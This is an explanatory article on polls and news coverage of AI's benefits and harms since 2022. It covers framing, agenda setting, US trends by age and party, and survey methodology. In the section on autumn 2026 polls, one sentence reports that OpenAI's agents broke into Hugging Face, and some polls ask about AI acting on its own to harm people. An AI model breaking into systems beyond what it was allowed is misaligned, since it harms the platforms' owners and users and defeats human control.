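# Public opinion and media coverage of AI's benefits and harms since 2022

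## What AI opinion surveys and media studies measure

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) covers what ordinary people think the technology does for them and to society, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Pollsters measure these views by asking samples of people a fixed set of questions. Communication researchers study the news stories and company statements from which many people first learn about AI. Both kinds of research began before 2022 but grew quickly after 30 November of that year, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025) describes ChatGPT as the fastest-growing technology product in history.

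ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples of generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Before ChatGPT, much of the AI that people encountered worked out of sight, ranking search results or flagging suspicious card payments, and few users had reason to form an opinion of it. ChatGPT answered typed questions in fluent prose, which gave millions of people a reason to form one. News coverage and academic interest also grew. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) counted articles about AI on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and found an average of 132 a month in the half-year before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month in the half-year after. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) gathered 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025, and more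 than half of them date from 2023 or 2024.

Most polls still ask about "AI", a much wider category than generative AI, so one respondent may picture a chatbot and another a medical scanner or a factory robot. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) gave each of their 48,340 respondents in 47 countries a description of one kind of AI, chosen at random from four: generative AI, AI that informs medical decisions, AI that informs hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. Few pollsters do this, so a figure for "AI" usually averages over whatever respondents had in mind.

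### Six judgements that polls run together

A poll headline such as "most people distrust AI" can come from any of several questions. Ana, an invented respondent, is a payroll clerk. She uses a chatbot every day to draft emails and explain spreadsheet formulas, and it saves her an hour. She checks every figure it gives her because some have been wrong. She also thinks software like it will cost many clerks their jobs and fill the internet with fakes. Here is how she might answer six questions.

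| Judgement | A question that gets at it | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to oneself | Does AI make your own work or life easier? | Yes, every day |
| Benefit to society | Is AI good or bad for humanity? | Bad, on balance |
| Emotion | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned |
| Trust in the system | Would you act on a chatbot's answer without checking it? | Rarely |
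| Trust in the company | Do the makers of AI put safety over profits? | Not sure |
| Wish for regulation | Should the government set stricter rules for AI? | Yes |

Ana's answers are consistent, but a pollster who asked only about use would count her among AI's adopters, and one who asked only about humanity would count her among its critics. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) makes the same distinction using a scheme from the researcher Koenig, which separates whether people will use AI themselves, whether they will hand decisions to it, and whether they think its spread is good for society. The paper's data come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll that includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. People's answers to that question are a poor guide to whether they use AI at all.

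Perceived benefit is how much good a respondent expects from AI, and perceived risk is how much harm. They are not opposite ends of one scale. In 2020 the psychologists Schepman and Rodway, whose work Flanders and Nungsari review, built a questionnaire that scores positive and negative attitudes to AI separately, and found that the same person can hold both. When asked about harm, some respondents will think of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss, and others of existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity.

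People's feelings about AI are related to these expectations but may not match them. In the best-known American survey question on these feelings, Pew Research Center asks whether more AI in daily life makes a person more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Someone who expects large gains and large dangers can choose "equally", and so can someone who has barely thought about AI.

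Trust causes the most confusion. In its plainest sense it is willingness to rely on an AI system, or on the people who build, run or regulate one. Biały and colleagues found that the word appears more than 100 times per paper on average in their 251 studies, although only about a tenth of those studies are specifically about trust. Researchers also measure it in different ways. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), the trust score is the average of three items, each rated from 1 to 5: that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe to use. A respondent who thinks AI is highly accurate but bad for most people, and answers 5, 1 and 3, gets the same average as one who has no strong view and answers 3 each time. The item about AI's effect on most people also belongs under benefit to society in Ana's table. The same study measures willingness to rely on AI's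 information and decisions, which many people would call trust, under a separate heading, willingness to adopt. Other instruments also differ on whether reliance is part of trust. A table of instruments in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) includes one whose designers treat intended reliance as an outcome related to trust but distinct from it.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI technology separately from trust in the AI industry. The technology score averages agreement with statements of trust in chatbots, large language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text), robots and game-playing AI. The industry score averages three answers, on trust in AI companies, on whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and on whether they can control all current and future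 versions of an AI. On the last two, "no" counts as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. A "not sure" therefore counts as a middling level of trust, though the respondent may simply not know.

Flanders and Nungsari describe two reasons people may view AI favourably. Some trust their institutions to govern it, while others distrust the officials or moderators who make decisions now and hope a machine will be fairer. Flanders and Nungsari also cite work showing that people often back stronger oversight even when they see benefits in AI, so support for regulation is poor evidence that someone wants less AI.

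### Framing and agenda setting

Researchers distinguish two ways that coverage can affect these judgements. One is framing. The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally, or what to do about it.

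The World Economic Forum and the news site KSL emphasized different findings from the same survey of more than 1,000 employers. The Forum released its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) in January 2025 with a press release headed "78 Million New Job Opportunities by 2030". That figure is the difference between a projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost, from all causes, including ageing populations and the shift to green energy as well as AI. The release presents a shortage of skills as the problem and retraining as the remedy. It mentions only much further down that 41% of employers plan to cut staff as AI automates certain tasks. KSL's story was headlined *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030* and began "Artificial intelligence is coming for your job". It mentioned that 77% of employers plan to retrain workers but left out the projected net gain of 78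 million jobs.

Both texts report the survey accurately, but the release presents AI as one of several forces in a growing job market, and the news story presents it as the reason for lay-offs. A second pair of stories differs in both framing and accuracy. In 2023 economists at the bank Goldman Sachs published a note on generative AI. Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* (2023) led with output, and CTV News' *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI* led with employment. Bloomberg reported a 7% rise in annual world output after a decade, worth about $7 trillion. CTV News mistakenly reported a rise of 7% annually over ten years, which would nearly double the world economy.

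Agenda setting is the effect of the amount of news coverage on which issues people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw tested this idea using the American presidential campaign of 1968. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they considered the main issues, and coded the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the prominence of the issues in major news items and their importance to voters was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

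McCombs and Shaw noted that this does not prove agenda setting. The candidates were campaigning on those issues, and both voters and editors could have been responding to them. The study also compared the town's voters as a group with the media as a group, rather than matching individual voters with what they had read. Studies of AI coverage face a similar problem. Coverage rose sixfold when ChatGPT appeared, but people also had more opportunities to try AI themselves, and either change could explain a later rise in concern.

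### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence on AI opinion comes mostly in five forms, and each suits a different question.

- Repeated polls, in which pollsters put the same question to new samples over the years, can answer whether opinion in a population has moved.
- With a cross-national poll, researchers ask the same questions in many countries at about the same time and learn where people are more hopeful or more worried.
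- Content analysis is the systematic coding of many texts, by people or software, and it can answer how much coverage there was, what it was about and in what tone.
- In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show respondents different messages and then ask them all the same questions, to find out whether a message changes answers.
- The study of an event, such as a product launch or an accident, compares opinion shortly before and shortly after, and can answer whether the event moved it.

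Sampling and margins of error, the range around a figure that chance alone could produce, limit all the polls, and each type of study also has its own limits. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 of their 47 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and could compare those answers with the ones they collected from November 2024 to January 2025. They interviewed different people each time, so they can report how a country's average shifted but not which individuals changed their minds. A question may also change meaning in translation, so they had translators turn each version back into the original language as a check.

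Content analysis requires judgement about which articles to include and how to classify them. Ryazanov and colleagues began with 15,539 articles found through Google searches, then removed duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that did not mention AI in their text. That left 5,846 articles, containing 49,120 sentences about AI. The sample did not include paywalled newspapers such as the New York Times. Software labelled each sentence by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a statement by a named speaker. To study how the articles linked AI to danger, two people read 400 sentences and marked whether each presented AI as a threat, as a help against a threat, or as neither. They agreed on just over three-quarters of the sentences.

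Entman criticized studies that add up positive and negative passages because they give a headline the same weight as a closing aside, and so may miss the impression readers take away. Even a correct reading of the text doesn't show how the audience interpreted it, because people notice what fits the ideas they already hold.

### When opinion can be credited to coverage

A poll may show that people who read a lot of AI news are more worried about AI than people who read little. The news may have worried them, but it is just as possible that worried people seek out the news, or that editors competing for readers supply what an anxious audience wants. Another factor, such as having a job exposed to AI, could cause both the reading and the worry. Adjusting for age, education and politics removes only the differences the pollster measured.

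Randomly assigning people to see different messages rules out other explanations for a difference between groups, apart from chance, because the groups are alike on average in everything else. Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When other participants read that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. The options were identical, so the wording made the difference. Such experiments don't reproduce ordinary life, in which people choose their news, forget most of it and hear the opposite the next day.

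Experiments with real news are rare. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Twitter posts about the broad policy areas concerned rose by 13,166 over the week, or about 63% of a normal day's volume. The figure measures discussion, so it is better evidence of agenda setting than of changed opinions. In a 2019 lecture on the project, King said such experiments are rare because researchers can seldom control what outlets publish, and because a published story may reach everybody, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

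King's lecture also listed close substitutes for random assignment, including hills that block a new television mast's signal to some households, and surprise events in the news. For AI, surprise events are the most practical. If an unforeseen event occurs while pollsters are interviewing, the people they reached the day before serve as a control group for those they reached the day after. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2019) describes this method. It works only if the date of a person's interview is unrelated to that person's opinions and nothing else important happened at the same time. For example, people who are hard to reach tend to answer late, and they may differ from those who pick up at once. Comparing the two surveys by Gillespie and colleagues is not a substitute for random assignment, because two years of new products, lay-offs, elections and personal experience separate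 them.

Even when an event happens during a survey, comparing responses from before and after it produces false positives more often than the published statistics suggest. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports over 45 million placebo tests on survey data from 40 countries, looking for effects where there should have been none. The usual methods found false effects at more than double the expected 5% rate, so a single event study with a result just past the conventional significance threshold is weak evidence that the event had an effect.

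Most research on AI opinion does not attempt causal comparisons. Of the studies Biały and colleagues collected, nearly 60% are surveys, 12.4% are survey experiments and 3.2% are analyses of news.

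## How American opinion of AI changed from 2021 to 2026

The United States has the longest run of identical questions about AI. The main series is the concerned/excited question, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results of all six surveys since 2021. Pew recruited its survey panel by drawing home addresses at random, so each survey is a probability sample, in which nearly every adult in the country has a known chance of selection. The June 2026 sample was 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of ±1.8 percentage points.

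The question text, which Pew Research Center (2026) published with the results, has stayed the same since 2022. Pew rotates the order of the two one-sided answers so that neither benefits from always being listed first.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
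| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. In about seven months, the share answering "more concerned" rose 14 points, while "equally both" fell 10 and "more excited" fell 5. Since then, concern has stayed between 50% and 52%. Differences of less than about 2.5 points between surveys of this size could plausibly be due to chance, so the small changes after 2023 mean little.

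The 2022 interviews began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, so that survey is close to a last measure of opinion from before generative AI became widely known. In 2023 only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), so most of the public knew the new chatbots second hand while national opinion was changing. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently from the later ones, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. The answers in 2022, under the shorter wording, were nearly the same.

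### Young adults and people aged 50 to 64 changed places

The overall share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed level since 2023 because large changes within age groups have cancelled each other out. The share in each age group has changed as follows.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
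| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Pew Research Center reported that in 2026, for the first time, a majority of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI. Their share had risen 13 points since 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell 12 points. It was 17 points higher than the under-30s' share in 2023 and 8 points lower in 2026. Only 7% of the older group were more excited than concerned in 2023 and 8% in 2026, so nearly all the movement must have been to "equally concerned and excited".

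The margin of error for a single age group is much wider than 1.8 points, so a gap of three or four points between two groups in one year may be due to chance. The changes above are larger than that, and the fall among those aged 50 to 64 continued across three surveys. Other pollsters have also found the rise among the young. Gallup and Bentley University ask each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of under-30s who answered "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

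Views of AI in medicine show the same pattern. Pew asked in 2022 and again in June 2026 whether using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments would lead to better or worse health for patients. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that national opinion hardly changed. But the share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30, by 11 points among Hispanic adults and by 12 points among Black adults. Among adults 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose 8 points to 42%.

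### Democrats overtook Republicans

Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Republicans were the more concerned party from the start of the series, and in 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), which counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. In June 2026 the shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

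Views of who should be trusted with AI changed even more. In August 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. When Gottfried and colleagues repeated the question in February 2026, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. The parties diverged on whether American companies would develop AI responsibly. About six in ten in each party lacked confidence in 2024, and by 2026 the share was 53% among Republicans and 65% among Democrats, while the national figure stayed at 59%.

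Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, while it rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed and stands at 46%.

A Republican president, Donald Trump, took office between the earlier and later surveys, and people often have more faith in a government run by their own party. That plausibly explains the swap on regulation. It is a weaker explanation for the change on the concerned/excited question, because Democrats' concern had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president.

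The size of the partisan gap on AI depends on the question. The gap was 7 points on Pew's question in June 2026. It was 24 points in September, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. The parties are much closer on what government should do. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation of AI. Matt Levendusky of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center described a "relative lack of partisan polarization" on AI compared with almost every other American issue.

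Neither party has gained much from this. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 voters in April 2026, and 51% said Democrats would handle AI better while 46% said Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error. In September, 39% of adults chose "neither" in a poll that offered it as an answer, and the two parties got 23% and 21%.

### Expected job losses

Americans' answers to Pew's question about AI and jobs have changed since 2023, while their answers to its question about how they feel about AI have not. In August 2024, 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% thought so, while 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were unsure. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, bringing them level with people aged 30 to 64.

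Two other pollsters, using different wording, also found more Americans expecting AI to reduce jobs. In 2026, 79% of Gallup's respondents expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share rose 13 points over the year, while the share expecting AI to create more jobs than it removes fell from 14% to 5%. The Quinnipiac University Poll asks about job opportunities in general, and the share expecting a decrease rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

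In the same Quinnipiac poll, 30% of respondents feared for their own job, up from 21% a year earlier. Far more expected AI to take work from Americans in general.

In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older Americans to believe AI will bring economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to worry that it will replace jobs they depend on.

### Why the concerned/excited series stayed level

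Negative views of AI rose more in some other repeated polls than in Pew's concerned/excited series. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share telling Pew they were more concerned than excited went from 50% to 52%. In Gallup's polls, the share seeing more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

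One likely reason is that Pew asks whether people's concern or excitement about AI is stronger, not how strong either feeling is. A person who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. The question measures shifts from mixed feelings to worry, which many people made in 2023, but reveals little about how worried they are afterwards. Pew's level results since 2023 are therefore compatible with deepening concern. Gallup's dip in 2025 is harder to reconcile with Pew's results, which show nothing similar that year.

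The medical research advocacy group Research!America has a longer but less frequent series of surveys, which asks people to choose between two statements. In 2020, about 52% agreed that AI has tremendous potential to improve life, and about 33% that it presents significant risks such as job loss, loss of privacy or data abuse. By 2026, the figures were 43% and 49%, according to *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026). The share who were not sure fell from around 16% to about 9%, so some of the growth in worry came as people made up their minds.

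### Worse for society than for oneself

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years, first on society and then on them personally (reported in Gottfried et al.).

| Expected effect over 20 years | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| On oneself | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

The share of Americans who expect AI to harm society is 24 points larger than the share who expect it to help. For the effect on themselves, the gap is 8 points. Few expect much benefit to society, but a fair number expect some for themselves. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic, and 48% of them expect AI to harm society and 37% expect it to harm them personally, compared with 37% and 28% of people aged 50 and over.

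Other surveys found similar gaps. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) web survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. In an Economist and YouGov poll (2026) from early March, 47% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 16% expected positive effects, much like Pew's result.

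People are more divided about how AI will affect their own lives. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens in which 28% expected a somewhat positive effect, 19% a somewhat negative one and 16% a very negative one. The 28% was the most common single answer, and the article presents it as a hopeful plurality, but the two negative answers total 35%.

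### The polls of autumn 2026

Four national polls came out within three weeks in September and early October 2026, as the midterm elections approached. All four came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Pew's June survey was done before the break-in.

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026), the earliest of the four, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public would like to slow AI development but not stop it. The Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, the source of the party figures on very serious risks, found that many people also expect large benefits, though YouGov described concern as rising quickly.

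In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That is compatible with the CBS result, since even the 30% wanted a conditional halt. When asked about independent safety standards for AI companies, 86% supported them even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them.

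Concern has probably grown, but the 73% can't be compared directly with the earliest polls on the subject to measure the increase, because the questions differed. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very, 27% somewhat). At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The same year, a Quinnipiac poll found that 54% expected AI to threaten humanity and 31% expected it to help, as reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. It takes less worry to be concerned that a future system could potentially threaten survival than to be concerned that AI will end the human race.

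The fourth poll came from the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September, the center asked 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel whether AI technology in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Associated Press's own account, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), adds that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow, and that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed than people over 60.

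In a February Pew poll, 63% said AI was moving "too quickly". The later poll's similar result does not prove that opinion stayed the same over the summer, because Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. In a May YouGov poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast. A clear majority gave that answer in all three polls, and no more than 8% in any of them supported going faster.

### The harms and benefits people name

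Jobs come up most often. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, pictured a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the highway he drives. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government's approach to AI to protect American workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

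Privacy worries are as common as worries about jobs. In February 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that the spread of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said it would be more secure. In September, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. So the 73% worried about human survival may include many who were thinking of terrorists or governments. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in education.

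Data centres are a newer source of complaints about AI. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that opinion of their effects on the environment and energy costs worsened between January and September 2026, though many people were unsure or unfamiliar with them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed new data centres in their own area, including 31% who were strongly opposed. Worry about AI's environmental effects also grew over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

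Optimism about AI is most common in science, and CBS News contrasts it with the worry about jobs. Medicine used to be another such area. Commenting on an April 2025 poll, the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal said most people saw promise in medical innovation but were wary of AI in daily life and more so in classrooms (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). By March 2026, Quinnipiac's respondents were divided about AI in health care. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% expected better health outcomes from AI, 36% expected worse, and 26% expected not much difference.

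Majorities still back AI in medicine when the task is limited and a person checks the result. Yam and colleagues found that 78% were open to AI translating for patients, two-thirds of them only if a human does a final review. But 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis or treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Views also differ by income, with 55% of upper-income adults expecting better health outcomes from AI, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults.

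People report more modest benefits from their own use. By February 2026 about half of adults used chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues asked these users how chatbots affected five parts of their lives. As a share of all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. The figures were 28% and 5% for being well informed, and 21% and 11% for creativity. Equal shares said chatbots helped and hurt their relationships, while most users saw no effect. Among chatbot users under 30, as many think the tools hurt their creativity as think they help it, according to Pew Research Center.

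Some of these doubts may come from seeing how good the tools have become. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to a person. Helping students with homework is the only task for which the share who think AI does better than people rose, from 26% to 29%.

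## How question wording, sampling and sponsors change poll results

In June 2026, 9% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more excited than concerned about AI. In October, 42% told the pollster Ipsos that AI was good for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Both pollsters interviewed people from randomly recruited panels, but they asked different questions and offered different answers, which explains most of the gap. Other polls' results differ because of who answered, or because an organization with a stake in AI paid for the questions.

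### How a probability panel works

Pew surveys a standing group of adults called the American Trends Panel. It recruits them by mailing households drawn at random from the US Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it invites the adult with the next birthday so that the choice is random.

Most people invited to join Pew Research Center's survey panel did not answer its June 2026 survey. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) reports the response rate at each stage. About 12% of those invited answered the recruitment survey, 74% of that group agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active by June, and 86% of the panellists sampled that month responded. Multiplied together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%.

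The 3% may differ from everyone else, and pollsters try to correct this by weighting. Suppose a group makes up 30% of adults but only 20% of a sample of 1,000. Each of its 200 members then counts as 1.5 people, and each of the other 800 counts as 0.875. Pew weights by age, sex, education, race, region, party, 2024 vote, internet use, religion and volunteering. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster measures. If people who dislike technology avoid panels even when they match panel members on all these traits, Pew's figures understate concern, and Pew couldn't detect the error from its own data.

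Weighting also makes a sample less precise. For a percentage p from a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 3,488 people and a result near 50%, that is 1.7 points, and Pew's published margin is 1.8. *Polling on AI usage* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, gives a standard formula for the number of unweighted interviews that would be equally precise: the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, the 1,000 interviews are as precise as 941 unweighted ones. Epoch AI also reports 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% ones, so its results look more precise beside another pollster's.

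### Whether a two-point rise is a rise

Pew's share of people more concerned than excited went from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 5,023 adults for the earlier survey. Under simple random sampling, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48/3,488) = 2.2 points.

Combining the two published margins of error, which allow for weighting, gives √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points. A two-point rise is within that combined margin. Pew publishes whole numbers, so the unrounded rise could be anywhere from one to three points, and it would exceed the margin only near the top of that range.

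Pew had already measured 52% in the summer of 2023, so the 52% reported in 2026 was not a new high, though some press reports treated it as a breakthrough. In August 2026, Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, described AI scepticism as "skyrocketing" and compared 52% with 37% in 2021. Futurism's summary of the article said that scepticism had crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time. That is true only of adults under 30, whose 55% is the new result in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Tangermann also concluded that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it, but Pew's question is about concern, not trust.

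Bloomberg reported an 11% increase in the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good, but the rise, from 44% to 55%, is 11 percentage points, or 25%. Part of it may come from people making up their minds, since the share giving no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the year, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

Interviewing the same people twice makes it easier to detect a change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in both early spring and early summer for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Treating the two surveys as separate samples puts the true rise between 6.9 and 16.6 points. Averaging each person's change narrows the range to between 9.0 and 16.1 points, because differences between the people in the two samples no longer matter.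 The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error by either method.

Results for subgroups are much less certain. Among under-30s in Annenberg's surveys, the share expecting a negative impact fell from 53% to 47%, the opposite of the trend that Pew and Gallup found among young adults. But only 222 under-30s answered in spring and 213 in summer, and the margin of error for a difference between groups that small is about 12 points.

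### Opt-in panels

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for a reward. The pollster fills quotas from this pool and weights the result to match the population. Some pollsters also use river sampling, inviting people through adverts or links while they browse. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of entering the sample. Ipsos (2026), which used these methods in 20 countries, therefore states that margins of error do not apply to such polls. It instead publishes a "credibility interval" of 5.3 points for each country after weighting.

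Others publish a margin of error anyway. CBS News (2026) gave ±2.7 points for a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults by YouGov, which recruits its panel this way and whose polls also supplied several figures in the previous section. Such a margin measures chance variation and assumes that weighting has removed every other difference between the panel and the public.

Opt-in polls sometimes give badly wrong results. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, the figure was 3%. Careless answering can produce such errors. If a tenth of a sample ticks yes or no at random, a belief that 3% of people hold will appear to have nearly 8% support, while one that half of them hold will stay at 50%. The error is therefore largest for rare views, and strong enthusiasm for AI is fairly rare. Pollsters with probability panels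 also check for careless answers. Pew removes people who always choose the first or last answer, and Ipsos, which ran Epoch AI's survey, removes anyone who claims to use a made-up AI service.

The CBS News poll shows a difference in that direction. In it, 18% said AI would increase the number of jobs in the country, compared with 5% in Pew's June survey and 7% in Quinnipiac's in March. The shares expecting fewer jobs were closer, at 65%, 71% and 70% respectively. But 14% chose "not sure" in Pew's survey, an answer CBS News did not offer, so the sample may not be the cause of the difference.

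### Five probability surveys compared

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 for the data site Our World in Data. Roser left out opt-in polls because of failures like the Holocaust result. Quinnipiac's interviewers called random phone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels with randomly recruited members.

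Pollsters' questions differ in both subject and answer choices. Pew asks how more AI in daily life makes people feel. Gallup, in its survey with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's own daily lives, with no middle answer. Annenberg asks about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative with "equal" in the centre. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the Washington Post, asks whether AI is good or bad for society.

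| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Negative | Middle | Positive | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% | not reported |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |
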